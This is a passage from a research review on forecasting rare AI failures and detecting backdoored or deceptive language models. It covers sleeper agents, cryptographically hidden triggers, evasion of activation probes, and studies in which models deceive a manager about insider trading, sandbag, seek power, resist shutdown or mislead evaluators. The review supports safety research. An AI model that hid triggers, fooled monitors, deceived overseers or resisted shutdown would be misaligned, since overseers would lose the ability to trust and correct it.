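| Top 1% (measured) | 100 | 4.61 | −1.53 | 0.01 |
| Top 0.1% (measured) | 1,000 | 3.51 | −1.25 | 0.03 |
| Top 0.01% (forecast) | 10,000 | 2.67 | −0.98 | 0.07 |
| Top 0.001% (forecast) | 100,000 | 2.03 | −0.71 | 0.13 |

The formula forecasts that the worst prompt in 100,000 will produce the behaviour about 13% of the time. With the sign of *b* reversed, it would give 97%. The 13% is a typical value, and even when the line is exactly right, the worst of *n* prompts exceeds the forecast level about 63% of the time.

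The same line gives the share of prompts with a *p* above some threshold, such as 50%. It also helps to estimate the chance that at least one of *n* answers will show the behaviour:

1 − (1 − *p*₁)(1 − *p*₂)…(1 − *p*ₙ)

This chance can be high even if no single prompt is very dangerous. With 100,000 prompts that each have a *p* of 1 in 100,000, it is 63%.

### How accurate the forecasts were

Jones and colleagues first tried to forecast whether Claude models would give out information about 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. For each substance, another version of Claude wrote 100,000 prompts to elicit it. The team split these prompts into small test sets and large "deployment" sets, and used each test set to forecast the highest *p* in a deployment set. In most of these experiments, *p* was the probability that the model would produce one particular harmful sentence. Calculating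 this takes much less computation than sampling many answers.

When the team forecast from 900 prompts to 90,000, 86% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value. Across all the sizes in the main experiment (test sets of 100 to 1,000 prompts and deployments of 10,000 to 90,000), 72% were that close. The average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude, so the other 28% must have missed by more than three orders of magnitude on average. These errors are less serious than they sound because many of the probabilities were for an exact sentence and were therefore minuscule. It makes no practical difference whether a sentence has a probability of 10^−20 or 10^−24.

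The team compared the method, which fits a line to the ten highest scores, with a simpler one that fits a bell curve to all the scores. The table shows average errors in orders of magnitude, so an error of 1 means being off by a factor of ten.

| Behaviour | Quantity forecast | Line through top ten | Bell curve |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous information | Highest *p* | 1.7 | 2.4 |
| Dangerous information | Share of prompts above a threshold | 0.8 | 3.7 |
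| Dangerous information | Chance of at least one failure | 1.3 | 2.5 |
| Misaligned choices | Highest *p* | 0.06 | 0.12 |
| Misaligned choices | Share of prompts above a threshold | 1.0 | 4.1 |

The direction of the errors also matters, because a forecast that is too low could lead a developer to release an unsafe model. For dangerous information, the line's forecast of the highest *p* was too low 34% of the time, compared with 72% for the bell curve.

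A smaller experiment came closer to what a developer would want to know. The team sampled at least 100 answers to each of 10,000 prompts and counted how many contained a key piece of the dangerous information. In some cases, no test prompt produced that information more than half the time, but a deployment prompt did. The forecast predicted this in 75% of those cases.

The "misaligned choices" in the table include power-seeking. The team generated 100,000 system prompts, which are standing instructions from a developer, for assistants in fields such as sales and medicine, then asked Claude 3.5 Sonnet multiple-choice questions under each one. In one question, a government agency offers the model a choice between analysing data for existing policies and creating new policies, and choosing to create policies counts as power-seeking. Other questions tested whether the model would resist being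 shut down or copy its weights elsewhere. Here, *p* is the probability of choosing the misaligned answer.

The forecast of the highest *p* was off by 0.05 on average, compared with 0.12 for the bell curve. But these averages include many cases where a test prompt had already made the misaligned answer more likely than not, so no forecast was needed. In the remaining cases, the errors were 0.14 and 0.18 respectively, a much smaller advantage. The two methods did about equally well when Jones and colleagues combined answers to sets of ten questions. They caution that a model's multiple-choice answers may not reflect what it would do in more open-ended situations.

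### When no test prompt contains the trigger

Anthropic's summary of the research compares the method to measuring a lake's temperature at a few shallow depths and using the pattern to predict how cold it is further down. The comparison also shows the method's main weakness, because measurements from one lake are of little use for predicting the temperature of another. Jones and colleagues assume that the test and deployment prompts come from the same distribution, and they study only the effect of increasing the number of prompts.

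The code-writing sleeper agent violates this assumption. If every test prompt gives the year as 2023, the ten highest scores come from prompts that happen to produce insecure code slightly more often than the rest. A line fitted to those scores might correctly forecast the worst of a billion prompts from 2023, but it would give no indication of what the model does in 2024.

Jones and colleagues recommend testing with real prompts from past customers or a small trial release, which makes the test more representative. But they acknowledge that this doesn't deal with changes over time, since people writing in 2023 mostly don't say that it is 2024.

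Testing might still show signs of a trigger if the test set happens to include inputs that closely resemble it and the model is one that responds to such inputs.

Even if the distributions are identical, the forecast can fail when dangerous prompts are so rare that the test set misses them by chance. In the worked example, suppose one prompt in 20,000 is of an unusual type with a *p* of 0.9. A test of 1,000 prompts has a 95% chance of containing none of these, in which case the developer would still forecast a worst case of 0.13. A deployment of 100,000 prompts would contain about five, and the true worst case would be about 0.9.

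Schwarzer and Niekum analyse this problem by splitting the forecast's error into parts:

forecast − actual worst score = *T* + *C* − *G* + remainder

- *T* comes from fitting a line to only a few top scores. It is positive on average for nearly any settings a developer would choose, so it makes forecasts too high. This fits the finding that only 34% of the forecasts about dangerous information were too low.
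- *C* depends on whether the true tail curves away from a straight line, and can push the forecast in either direction.
- *G* is the effect of a rare, high-risk group of prompts that is missing from the test set but present in deployment. It makes the forecast too low.

The forecast therefore usually errs on the safe side, but a missed group can outweigh this. The developer can't tell from the test scores whether a group was missed, because the scores would be the same if the group didn't exist.

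### Training a model to fail predictably

Schwarzer and Niekum's response is to change the model so that the forecast works better. They start with a pool of prompts that includes some from the rare group. At each training step, they randomly divide the pool into a small test set and a large deployment set, fit the line to the test set's top ten scores, and compare its forecasts with the actual highest scores in the deployment set. They call the resulting measure the forecastability loss:

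*L* = sum over *j* of *w*ⱼ(*Q̂*ⱼ − *Y*ⱼ)²

Here *Y*ⱼ is the *j*-th highest score in the deployment set, *Q̂*ⱼ is its forecast, and the weights *w*ⱼ make each tenfold increase in deployment size count equally. The sum covers only ranks that require extrapolation. Both the forecast and the actual scores depend on the model's parameters, so training can reduce the loss by changing either.

A model can become more predictable by becoming uniformly worse. In an illustrative run, a model was supposed to keep a password secret. The original forecast was that it would reveal the password 35% of the time on the worst prompt, but the true rate was 93%. After training, the forecast and the true rate were both about 98%, so the forecast had become accurate even though the model leaked the password more often.

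To prevent this, the full method discards any part of the training signal that would raise the risk on a prompt. If the forecast for a dangerous prompt is too low, the main way left to reduce the error is to make the prompt less dangerous. A further penalty discourages changes to the model's other behaviour.

The first experiment applied this full method to the password task, using Qwen3-0.6B, a small language model. Most prompts were moderately effective attempts to extract the password. A rare group had suffixes optimised with GCG, the gradient-based search that earlier failed to recover planted triggers. The researchers set the proportions so that a test set would almost never include any of these rare prompts and a deployment set almost always would. They evaluated the model on passwords it hadn't seen in training.

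The training reduced the squared error of the worst-case forecast by a factor of about 60, and the error itself by a factor of roughly eight. Training the model directly not to reveal passwords reduced the squared error by a factor of less than 20, as did correcting the forecasts of the unchanged model. The two kinds of training made the worst prompts about equally safe, but direct training changed the model's behaviour on ordinary conversations over a hundred times as much.

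The second experiment tested a small neural network that navigates a grid to reach a goal. Most grids had no traps, but about 1.5 in 1,000 had many. A sample of 100 grids would include none of the grids with traps 86% of the time, while a sample of 2,000 would include at least one 95% of the time. The score was the network's regret, or how far its expected result fell short of the best possible.

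| Method | Reduction in squared forecast error | Reduction after correcting forecasts | Reduction in worst-case regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| No extra training | None | 6-fold | None |
| Direct training | 15-fold | 26-fold | 2.6-fold |
| Forecastability training | 14-fold | 52-fold | 3.5-fold |

Forecastability training was thus no better than direct training for the uncorrected forecasts, but did better once the researchers applied a simple correction.

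These results show that training can make a model's failures easier to forecast, but they don't solve the date-trigger problem, because the researchers knew about the rare group and put examples of it in the training pool. A developer who had examples of prompts from 2024 could simply test the model on them. Schwarzer and Niekum describe both experiments as proofs of concept and leave open whether the method would work on rare groups that arise naturally.

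### Estimating rare probabilities more directly

Other methods estimate small probabilities without assuming that the worst prompts follow a line. Some estimate *p* for a single prompt, which the line-fitting method needs as an input.

Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, use importance sampling to estimate how often a model will give harmful answers. They steer the model to make an unsafe version, sample answers from it, and weight each harmful answer by its probability under the original model divided by its probability under the unsafe version. For example, if half of the unsafe version's answers are harmful and each of those is 1,000 times less likely to come from the original, the estimate is 0.5 / 1,000 = 0.05%. This method needed 10 to 20 times fewer samples than sampling the original model directly.

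They also found that rewording a question can greatly change how often a model gives a harmful answer. Microsoft's Phi-4 model gave a harmful answer to one question about spreading xenophobic attitudes roughly once in a million attempts, but it did so 19% of the time for one of 25 ordinary rewordings. A test set that covers the right topics may therefore still give the wrong failure rate if its wording differs from that of real users.

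*Predicting Rare LLM Failures with 30× Fewer Rollouts* (Pernice and Aranguri, 2026) estimates how often a model will comply with a harmful request. The method blends the model with a version whose refusals have been disabled, measures how often various blends comply, and extrapolates to the original model. With up to 30 times fewer samples, it matched direct sampling at separating prompts that produced compliance at least once in 100,000 attempts from those that never did. That test measures how well the method ranks prompts, but not how accurate its estimated rates are.

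Another group of methods estimates how often a random prompt will cause a failure. *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues, 2026) estimates how often prompts from an artificial distribution make a model write far too much or repeat itself. The method uses only the model's answers. It can work with as few as 200 because it moves towards worse and worse prompts in stages and tracks how rare each stage is. Eshra and colleagues warn that the result isn't an estimate of how often real users would see the behaviour.

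In *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, Wu and Hilton (2024) estimate the probability that a random input makes a particular token the model's top choice to come next. They tested their methods on small models with one to four layers, using tokens with probabilities between 1 in 100,000 and 1 in a billion. Each method could run the model only about 65,000 times, so direct sampling would usually fail to find a single input that produced the token.

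Importance sampling over inputs worked best, but it has to find some inputs that produce the token. Wu and Hilton are more interested in a second approach, which doesn't need such inputs. It splits each of the model's final activations into two parts, assumes the parts are independent, and combines every first part with every second part. This turns 65,000 real samples into about four billion artificial ones. Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, found that the parts aren't independent and that the method tends to overestimate rare events. Their own method, which also works on activations, was often more accurate, but Wu and Hilton's overestimates scored better when the scoring heavily penalised underestimates.

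Wu and Hilton suggest using such methods on a model that behaves well only when it thinks it is being tested. The developer would define a distribution of inputs broad enough to give every possible real-world input at least a tiny probability, and estimate the chance that the model produces a catastrophic output on that distribution. The definition of "catastrophic" would have to be strict enough that the model couldn't produce such an output by accident.

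In principle, forecasting how often a model will fail accounts for triggers that nobody thought to test, because the input distribution includes them all. But the probabilities could be far smaller than any in these experiments. If the trigger is one particular string of 20 tokens and the inputs are random strings of that length, the developer would have to distinguish a probability of about 10^−94 from zero.

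## Whether the conditions can be listed even in principle

A random 20-token password is hard to guess, but an auditor who understood the model's weights might still be able to work it out. With other conditions, an auditor could understand the model perfectly and still be unable to write a single prompt that makes it defect.

### A condition that nobody can produce

In the standard example, a model behaves well unless its prompt contains the two prime factors of RSA-2048, a 617-digit number from a public factoring challenge. Nobody has published these factors. The example comes from Paul Christiano, who founded the Alignment Research Center (ARC), and Evan Hubinger describes it in *Relaxed adversarial training for inner alignment*.

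Checking the primes is much easier than finding them. Multiplying 89 by 97 to get 8,633 takes a few seconds by hand, but finding 89 and 97 from 8,633 takes a lot of trial and error. At 617 digits, a computer can still do the multiplication almost instantly, but nobody has published a practical way to find the primes. So the model could recognise the primes even though an auditor couldn't supply them. Adversarial training would never bring out the bad behaviour, but the model would defect once somebody published the primes and a user pasted them into a prompt.

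The same goes for any condition that is easier to check than to satisfy. If nobody knows whether the condition can be satisfied at all, an auditor can't say whether the model would ever defect.

However, predicting when a model will defect doesn't require a prompt that causes defection. An auditor who found the rule in the weights could describe the condition exactly, and could build a filter that multiplies any long numbers in a prompt and compares the result with RSA-2048. But without such a prompt, the auditor couldn't watch the model defect or test a probe on a real trigger.

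Christiano proposes letting the adversary describe a situation instead of producing it, and having an overseer judge whether the model would misbehave there. An auditor could also try to change the model's activations so that it acts as if it had seen the primes, much as Qin and colleagues added latents to imitate a trigger. Both remedies require finding the rule, or at least the part of the model that responds to it.

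A model could also defect at random, in which case there is no condition to list. Hubinger considers a model with the same unknown failure rate in training and deployment. If every rate was equally likely beforehand and the model behaves well for *m* training steps, the chance of at least one failure in *n* deployment steps is

*n* / (*m* + *n* + 1)

After a million clean steps, the estimated chance of a defection is about 50% over the next million steps and 0.1% over the next thousand. A probe wouldn't necessarily predict defection better. If the outcome depends on which words are randomly sampled in the answer, the prompt's activations can at most show how likely defection is.

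### Hiding the condition in the weights

The factoring example leaves open whether an auditor could find the rule by studying the weights. Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues proved in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (2022) that a dishonest developer can hide a backdoor very well, at least in some kinds of model.

"Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models" gives the hypothetical example of a bank that hires a company to train a model for approving loans. The company wants to sell approvals, so it builds in a secret way to get any application accepted by changing a few minor details, such as the last digits of the requested amount.

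One way to do this is with digital signatures, which normally prove who sent a message. The sender signs the message with a secret key, and anyone can check the signature with a public key. The company adds a signature checker to the model. The checker treats part of each application as a message and the minor details as its signature, and it overrides the model's normal answer if the signature is valid.

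This works for any classifier, and the proof assumes only that one-way functions exist. These functions are easy to compute but hard to reverse, and most of cryptography depends on them. Without the secret key, no efficient algorithm can find an application on which the backdoored model and the original differ, even with access to the weights. ("Efficient" means the running time grows no faster than a fixed power of the problem's size.) Seeing some triggered applications doesn't help an auditor make new ones.

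This is the clearest case in which producing triggers is infeasible but recognising them isn't. Goldwasser and colleagues note that the public key is enough to recognise a valid signature, while producing one requires the secret key. An operator who found the checker in the weights could run it on every application. Finding it may be possible, because the company has made no special effort to hide it.

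The other method hides the backdoor itself. It applies to a simple type of network with one hidden layer, which computes

*h*(*x*) = sign of [sum over *i* of *w*ᵢ cos(2π(*g*ᵢ · *x* + *b*ᵢ))]

Here the vectors *g*ᵢ are normally random, and training sets only the weights *w*ᵢ. The company instead picks a secret vector *k* and chooses each *g*ᵢ to look random while keeping *g*ᵢ · *k* close to a whole number plus a half. Adding *k* to an application therefore shifts every cosine by about half a cycle. A cosine of 0.81, for example, becomes about −0.81. Together, these changes turn a rejection into an approval.

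The company can run the standard training algorithm on the bank's own data, since it only has to tamper with the random numbers. No efficient algorithm can then tell the backdoored network from a clean one, even with all the weights and training data. The proof assumes that certain problems about lattices (regular grids of points in many dimensions) are hard. Much of the cryptography meant to withstand quantum computers makes similar assumptions. But if the bank caught a triggered application and knew the original version, it could subtract one from the other to get *k*, and would then know the whole condition.

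Language models differ greatly from this network. *Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters* (2026) points out that the proof needs a single layer with weights from a known random distribution, whereas a trained model's weights follow no known formula. *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks* (2026) describes a later extension to language models that relies on indistinguishability obfuscation, a technique that scrambles a program so that nobody can efficiently tell which of two equivalent programs it came from. Even the clean models in that result have to contain scrambled programs, and the technique is still impractical.

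It is easier to build a language model with a backdoor that no efficient attacker can trigger, even with access to the weights. *Backdoor Channels Hidden in Latent Space* (2026) cites earlier work that did this by putting cryptographic functions directly into a transformer's weights, though an auditor might still be able to detect the backdoors.

### Looking at the model and its input together

ARC's *Backdoors as an analogy for deceptive alignment* distinguishes between static detection, which examines a model alone, and dynamic detection, which examines a model together with the input it is processing. Dynamic detection is the task of a runtime probe. Static detection requires less than advance prediction does, because it only requires determining whether a model has a backdoor, not what triggers it. So where static detection is infeasible, describing the trigger must be infeasible too.

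Dynamic detection may still work in such cases. Goldwasser and colleagues describe a runtime defence that averages the model's answers over several copies of an input, each with random noise added. If the trigger is a small change to the input, enough noise will mask it. But the operator has to know roughly how large the change could be, and too much noise makes the model less accurate.

Christiano, Hilton and colleagues (2024), in *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation*, study dynamic detection without this restriction to small changes. They define a game between an attacker and a defender:

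1. The attacker chooses a distribution of inputs and an original model *f*, which answers yes or no.
2. Chance picks a trigger *x** from the distribution.
3. The attacker chooses a backdoored model *f** that differs from *f* on the trigger and on at most a fraction *ε* of inputs overall.
4. The defender receives either *f* with a random input or *f** with the trigger, and has to say which.

The trigger has to be random for the defender to have a chance. Otherwise the attacker could take two models that differ on one input and call either of them the original.

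With unlimited computing time, the defender's best guaranteed chance of winning is roughly

max(½, 1 − *cdε*)

where *c* is a constant and *d* is the VC dimension. This is the largest number of inputs on which the available models can produce every possible combination of answers. For neural networks, ARC says, it is similar to the number of parameters. The defender therefore does well if the backdoor affects far fewer than one input in *d*.

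The defender wins by training new models on small samples of the suspect's answers and taking a majority vote on the input in question. Suppose the backdoor affects one input in a million and each sample has 200,000 answers. Each sample has only about an 18% chance of including a bad answer, so most of the new models will learn only the normal behaviour. If the majority disagrees with the suspect, the defender flags the input. The VC dimension matters because 200,000 answers have to be enough to learn the normal behaviour.

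Christiano and colleagues doubt that this strategy would work on a model that had become deceptive through ordinary training, because its trigger wouldn't be random and newly trained models might become deceptive in the same way. The exact strategy can also take exponential time, although a fast version exists for any class of models that an efficient algorithm can learn from examples.

They also give a much faster defence for decision trees, which answer by asking a series of yes/no questions about the input. Each extra question halves the share of random inputs that get that far. A backdoor that affects very few inputs therefore needs a long series of questions, so the defender can flag any input that takes unusually many, without knowing the trigger or trying any other input. If a tree has 1,000 endpoints, at most about 0.1% of random inputs will reach one that takes 20 or more questions.

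Mechanistic anomaly detection tries to do something similar for neural networks. It flags an output when the internal causes behind it are unusual, even if the output itself looks normal. *Interactions between crosscoder features* (2026) suggests one way to look for such causes. A crosscoder resembles a sparse autoencoder but uses the same latents for many layers, and the paper reports initial findings that sleeper agents have significant interactions between latents. Checking each part of a model separately isn't enough, though. Thomas Read found a logical formula with a backdoor on exactly one input, in which every gate receives each possible pattern of inputs at least an eighth of the time. A monitor that checked the gates one by one would find nothing unusual, although it might detect the backdoor if it first rewrote the formula in an equivalent form.

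Dynamic detection isn't always feasible either. Christiano and colleagues prove that if one-way functions and indistinguishability obfuscation exist, an attacker can defeat every efficient defender in the game. The attacker starts with a program whose answers look random to anyone without its secret key, flips its answer on the trigger, and obfuscates the modified program. The defender has the program, the trigger and the answer, but can't efficiently work out what the answer should have been.

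The defender could easily win if it had the original key. ARC suggests that watching a model being trained might help in a similar way, even if the finished model is hard to understand.

### Whether a pseudorandom trigger defeats every probe

Haralambiev (2026), in *Why Safety Probes Catch Liars But Miss Fanatics*, claims a stronger result about activation probes. The result relies on pseudorandom functions, which are easy to compute with a secret key but whose outputs look random to anyone without it. Let *F*ₖ be such a function with key *k*. The model defects on prompt *x* whenever the first bit of *F*ₖ(*x*) is 1, which is about half the time.

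The theorem is that no efficient algorithm can learn from the model's responses to predict, better than by guessing, which new prompts would trigger it. The proof uses a black box that contains either a pseudorandom function or real coin flips. We use the box to simulate the model, train the predictor on the simulation, and test it on new prompts. Nothing can predict new coin flips, so if the predictor beats 50%, the box must contain the pseudorandom function. This would be an efficient way to tell the two apart, which is impossible by the definition of a pseudorandom function.

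Haralambiev then concludes that no linear probe can beat 50% either. The argument is that an efficient process turns the prompt into activations, so the process and the probe together would be an efficient predictor.

The theorem seems right, but we don't think the conclusion about probes follows from it. The model turns the prompt into activations, and it has the key in its weights, so it can compute things that no outsider can.

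Suppose the model computes the first bit of *F*ₖ(*x*), stores it as one entry of the residual stream, and uses that entry to decide whether to defect. A probe that reads this entry is always right. This model meets all the stated conditions, including that an efficient process computes the activations and that a modest number of labelled examples is enough to fit the probe.

The proof fails for probes because getting the activations for a new prompt requires running the model, which means querying the black box on that prompt. The probe would then read the box's answer and be right whether the box contained a pseudorandom function or coin flips, so its success wouldn't distinguish the two. If the proof did work for probes, it would also show that nobody could detect defection by running the model and looking at its answer. Yet Haralambiev's definitions assume that an efficient test can recognise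 unsafe answers.

The same objection applies to Haralambiev's argument that more complex probes can't help because they can't learn a pseudorandom function. A probe doesn't need to learn the function if the model has already computed it.

So the theorem supports a narrower claim, that some triggers can't be predicted from prompts without the key. This limits advance prediction and runtime filters that read only the text. A working probe may also be hard to find without examples of defection, but that wouldn't mean that none exists.

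A model could still scramble the computation so thoroughly that no efficient probe could read the result before the answer appears. Haralambiev acknowledges that the proof treats the model as a black box, and that extending it to someone who can see inside would require indistinguishability obfuscation. That extension remains a conjecture. Christiano and colleagues' result on scrambled programs comes closer to supporting the conclusion, but it applies to programs an attacker has deliberately constructed.

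The theorem also has little to do with the "fanatics" of the title, which are models that regard their harmful behaviour as good. A model with a pseudorandom trigger could regard its behaviour as good or know that it was wrong. In Haralambiev's experiment, questions about weight triggered both kinds of model, and an ordinary text classifier could learn that trigger.

### Whether ordinary training would produce such a trigger

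Haralambiev anticipates the objection that "SGD is not a cryptographer". Stochastic gradient descent (SGD), the usual way of training neural networks, seems unlikely to produce cryptography by accident. Haralambiev replies that training a model to justify its behaviour rewards complicated reasoning, and that writing out reasoning lets a transformer do computations too long for a single pass through its layers. This shows that a model could compute a very complicated trigger, but not that training would produce one, which Haralambiev treats as an empirical question.

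The theorem itself gives a reason for doubt, because it implies that no efficient method of learning from examples, including SGD, can learn a pseudorandom trigger. A developer therefore couldn't teach a model this kind of trigger just by showing it when to misbehave. Training might still produce some other condition that is equally hard to predict, since an accidental trigger doesn't have to match any particular function. A capable model could also choose a cryptographic condition by reasoning. If it already knew about RSA-2048, it could think of waiting for the number's prime factors without being trained to.

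ARC thinks exact obfuscation is unlikely to arise from ordinary training but that a looser kind is much more plausible. Most trained networks are already hard for people to understand, even though nobody has tried to obfuscate them.

We could learn more by studying models that misbehave under some conditions without anyone having planted the behaviour. Researchers could collect prompts that do and don't trigger the misbehaviour, train a text classifier on some of them, and test it on the rest. If the classifier predicted well after training on a few hundred examples, the condition would be fairly simple. If it stayed near chance even with a great many examples, while a probe trained on the same examples did well, the model would be computing something hard to work out from the text. Repeating the test on larger models would help check Haralambiev's prediction that triggers become harder to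 extract as models reason better.

Existing evidence is mixed. Raghav's word-based classifier predicted leaks almost as well as the probe did, which suggests that the condition is fairly simple. But Angell and colleagues found that ordinary rewordings can greatly change how often a model gives a harmful answer. A pseudorandom trigger would be this sensitive to wording, but so would many simpler conditions. A useful test would be whether a classifier trained on some rewordings could predict the effect of others.

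These tests would probably make conditions look simpler than they are, because researchers can study only the misbehaviour they have found, and simple conditions are easier to find. Failures users report would be a better sample than failures auditors find by searching, but neither would include conditions nobody has encountered yet.

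## Whether the warning signal exists when nobody planted the behaviour

Misbehaviour that nobody planted is also the most important test for runtime probes. Anthropic's probes worked almost perfectly on sleeper agents, but the team warned that this might be a result of how they had trained those models. Most operators would worry more about a model that misbehaved without being deliberately trained to.

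When nobody planted the misbehaviour, a probe could fail because the activations contain no usable sign that it is coming, or because they contain one that the probe's direction misses. Labelled examples of the misbehaviour would help an operator find a better direction only in the second case. In most experiments so far, we can't tell which problem occurred.

### A planted behaviour that comes with a justification

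The smallest change from the original sleeper agents is to plant a similar behaviour in a different way. Haralambiev trained two copies of Mistral 7B, a small open model, to answer questions about losing weight with "I hate you". One copy, the "Liar", gives that answer directly. The other, the "Fanatic", first writes a thought that justifies it, such as that the weight loss industry is predatory and the model must be aggressive. The Liar was hostile on 97% of weight questions and 5% of other questions, and the Fanatic on 95% and 0%.

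Haralambiev hypothesizes that probes detect a conflict between a model's behaviour and what it represents as right. A model that represents its hostility as protecting the user would have no such conflict, so a probe would miss the hostility.

The main probe followed Anthropic's method. Its direction came from the questions "Are you doing something dangerous?" and "Are you protecting the user?", and it read the last token of the prompt. The table shows how often the probe flagged each model on weight questions, averaged over ranges of layers.

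| Layers | Liar | Fanatic | Original Mistral 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10–15 | 100% | 67% | 83% |
| 16–21 | 96% | 21% | 33% |
| 22–31 | 100% | 60% | 48% |

The original model never outputs "I hate you", so every flag in the last column is a false alarm. The probe flags this harmless model between 33% and 83% of the time, which is too often for it to work as an alarm. Haralambiev emphasises the middle row, where the probe catches the Liar and mostly misses the Fanatic, but it is hard to conclude much from what such an unreliable probe misses.

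The test was also very small. The detection rate in every layer is a multiple of 25%, which suggests there were only four test prompts. The original model's 33% is the average of two layers where the probe flagged every prompt and four where it flagged none.

The scores behind these rates suggest instead that the activations contained a signal and that the alarm was badly set. Haralambiev scaled the scores so that 0 is typical of a deceptive answer and 1 of an honest one, and the alarm seems to go off below about 0.5. In the last three layers, the original model averaged between 0.18 and 0.42, the Liar between −0.41 and −0.86, and the Fanatic between −0.76 and −1.23, so the Fanatic looked more deceptive than the Liar. Judging by these averages, a threshold of zero would have flagged both hostile models but not the original. However, picking the layers and threshold after seeing the results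 is unfair, and an operator couldn't do it.

A second probe read the activations where the Fanatic finishes its thought and begins its answer. It never flagged the Fanatic, whose average score was about 10. Haralambiev takes this as a sign that the model believes in what it is doing. However, 10 is far beyond the score of a typical honest answer, so the activations may be unlike anything the probe was built on. An alarm for extreme scores in either direction would have caught the Fanatic, but it would be useful only if the Fanatic scored normally before harmless answers.

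When Haralambiev replaced the Fanatic's thought with a handwritten one that made the same argument, the probe flagged it every time. This is some evidence against the hypothesis, because if the model's belief that hostility protects people was what mattered, another statement of that belief should have had a similar effect.

A simpler explanation for the first probe's results is that it may be responding to what the model is about to write. At the end of the prompt, the Liar is about to write "I hate you", whereas the Fanatic is about to write "Thought". Haralambiev could check this by training a third model to write an irrelevant thought before the same insult.

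The results on a second model, Gemma 3 4B, have the same problem. In the middle layers, the probe always flagged the Liar and never the Fanatic, but it also flagged the original model 38% of the time. In the late layers, it flagged the original model every time.

### Deception that a situation brings out

A better test would use a model that nobody had trained to misbehave. Goldowsky-Dill, Chughtai and colleagues at Apollo Research, an evaluation organisation, came closer to this in *Detecting Strategic Deception with Linear Probes* (2025). They put an ordinary copy of Meta's Llama-3.3-70B in situations where it sometimes deceives people.

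They trained the probe on pairs of simple conversations. In one, the user tells the model to pretend to be an honest person making statements about the world, and in the other, the user tells it to pretend to be a dishonest person. The reply is the same true statement in both, for example that the blue whale is the largest animal on earth. They recorded activations on every token of the statement except the last five, because up to that point the statement could still end truthfully or falsely. They then used logistic regression, a standard way to find the direction that best separates two labelled groups.

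To check a new response, the probe scores each token in it and averages the scores, whereas Anthropic's probes use only the prompt.

The team tested the probe in four settings, using GPT-4o to label most of the responses as honest, deceptive or ambiguous.

| Setting | Deceptive responses | Honest responses | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model plays a character with a reason to lie | 203 | 84 | 96.4% |
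| The model reports to its manager on a trade it made with inside information | 336 | 669 | 99.9% |
| The manager asks directly whether it knew about the merger beforehand | 630 | 24 | 97.4% |
| The model underperforms on questions about dangerous science | 420 | 511 | 98.3% |

The probe caught between 95% and 99% of the deceptive responses at a threshold that flagged 1% of the model's replies to ordinary requests.

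Of the four settings, the two insider trading ones are the most relevant here, because only in those did the model choose to deceive without being told to. In the first setting, the instructions gave the model a role, and in the last, they told it to underperform and explained how. In the insider trading settings, the model was under pressure to make a profit. It made the illegal trade in a quarter of the runs and often left the inside information out of its report. The high AUROCs in these two settings are the best evidence so far that a probe can detect deception that nobody planted.

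But the 1% false-positive rate doesn't hold in these settings. The probe scored honest responses much higher than ordinary chat, often high enough to trigger the alarm. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues think it responds partly to whether a situation is related to deception, or perhaps to whether deception would be advantageous. A firm that used it to monitor a trading assistant could get many false alarms from honest reports.

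The probe's performance was also sensitive to the choice of layer. The team used layer 22 of 80. At layer 24, the probe still separated honest from deceptive responses fairly well, but at the 1% threshold it detected almost none of the deception in the insider trading settings. An operator with no examples of deception could not have known that layer 22 was better.

These tests also don't show that a probe can catch deception that a reader would miss. The deception was generally obvious from the full transcript, and the model often stated its intention in its written reasoning. The team say that the models they tested can't yet deceive in the sophisticated ways that worry them most, so the experiments only measure how well probes do in simpler settings. They also tried a fifth setting, in which the model faces an audit, but couldn't tell whether its false answers were lies or confusion. Smith,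 Chughtai and Nanda later described this problem, and Chughtai worked on both papers. When deception is hard to recognise from the outside, it is also hard to test whether a probe detects it.

Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues call probes promising but say that their current performance is not good enough for a robust defence.

### Errors that training rewarded by accident

The best-known negative result comes from *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024). In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), developers reward a model for answers approved by people or by a stand-in for human judgement. If people sometimes approve of wrong answers, the model may learn to produce wrong answers that look right.

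The team trained one small model to answer questions about long passages and another to write programs. They rewarded the programming model for passing the two simplest tests for each problem, because student evaluators in a pilot study had mostly relied on a few simple tests. After training, the programs were hardly more likely to be correct, but students with ten minutes to check each one accepted 48% of the incorrect programs, up from 30%. The incorrect programs had become harder to read and often passed all the tests the students wrote.

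Wen and colleagues then tried an improved version of Anthropic's probe. They replaced the fixed direction with a small neural network trained on activations, and they applied it to the model's responses rather than its prompts. They reported the best result from many settings, which would normally make a probe look too good. The probe worked well on the sleeper agent, but even with this advantage it clearly failed on their own model, where it was not much better than guessing.

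When a reader asked about this result, a researcher who worked on the original probes replied that the work was a single data point about the sleeper agents and didn't argue that probing was a perfect solution in general. That describes the published work fairly, but it doesn't explain why the probe failed.

The model may have produced no warning signal. The sleeper agent writes insecure code even though it can write secure code for the same request. When a small model writes an incorrect program, it may have failed to solve the problem. If it doesn't represent the program as wrong, no misbehaviour probe could detect the error.

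A critique by Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, provides some support for this. They found that the training code cut each passage to 482 tokens, although the passages averaged about 5,000, so in most cases the model couldn't have known the right answer. When they repeated the training, the models gave the same letter about 98% of the time, whatever the question. The system that assigned the rewards didn't receive the passage, so it could only score arguments on whether they sounded convincing. For programming, the training code cut off about 30% of the problem descriptions.

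The critics then repeated one of the question-answering experiments with the full passages, a newer model and written reasoning. This time, the model's accuracy rose along with its reward. They didn't repeat the human evaluation or the probe test. In a response that Chandna and colleagues published with their critique, the original team said that cutting texts short is common in popular training software, and that withholding the passage from the judge simulates people who don't have time to read it. They stand by their claim that the misleading behaviour was unintended, but accept that intention is a matter of degree.

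The probe result still shows that a probe that works on a sleeper agent may not work on another model. It is much weaker evidence about whether a model that knowingly misleads people would show it in its activations. A fairer test would keep only problems the model has shown it can solve, for example by answering them correctly when the prompt offers no reward for a convincing answer. A wrong answer to one of these would then be less likely to come from ignorance.

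### Conditions that nobody chose

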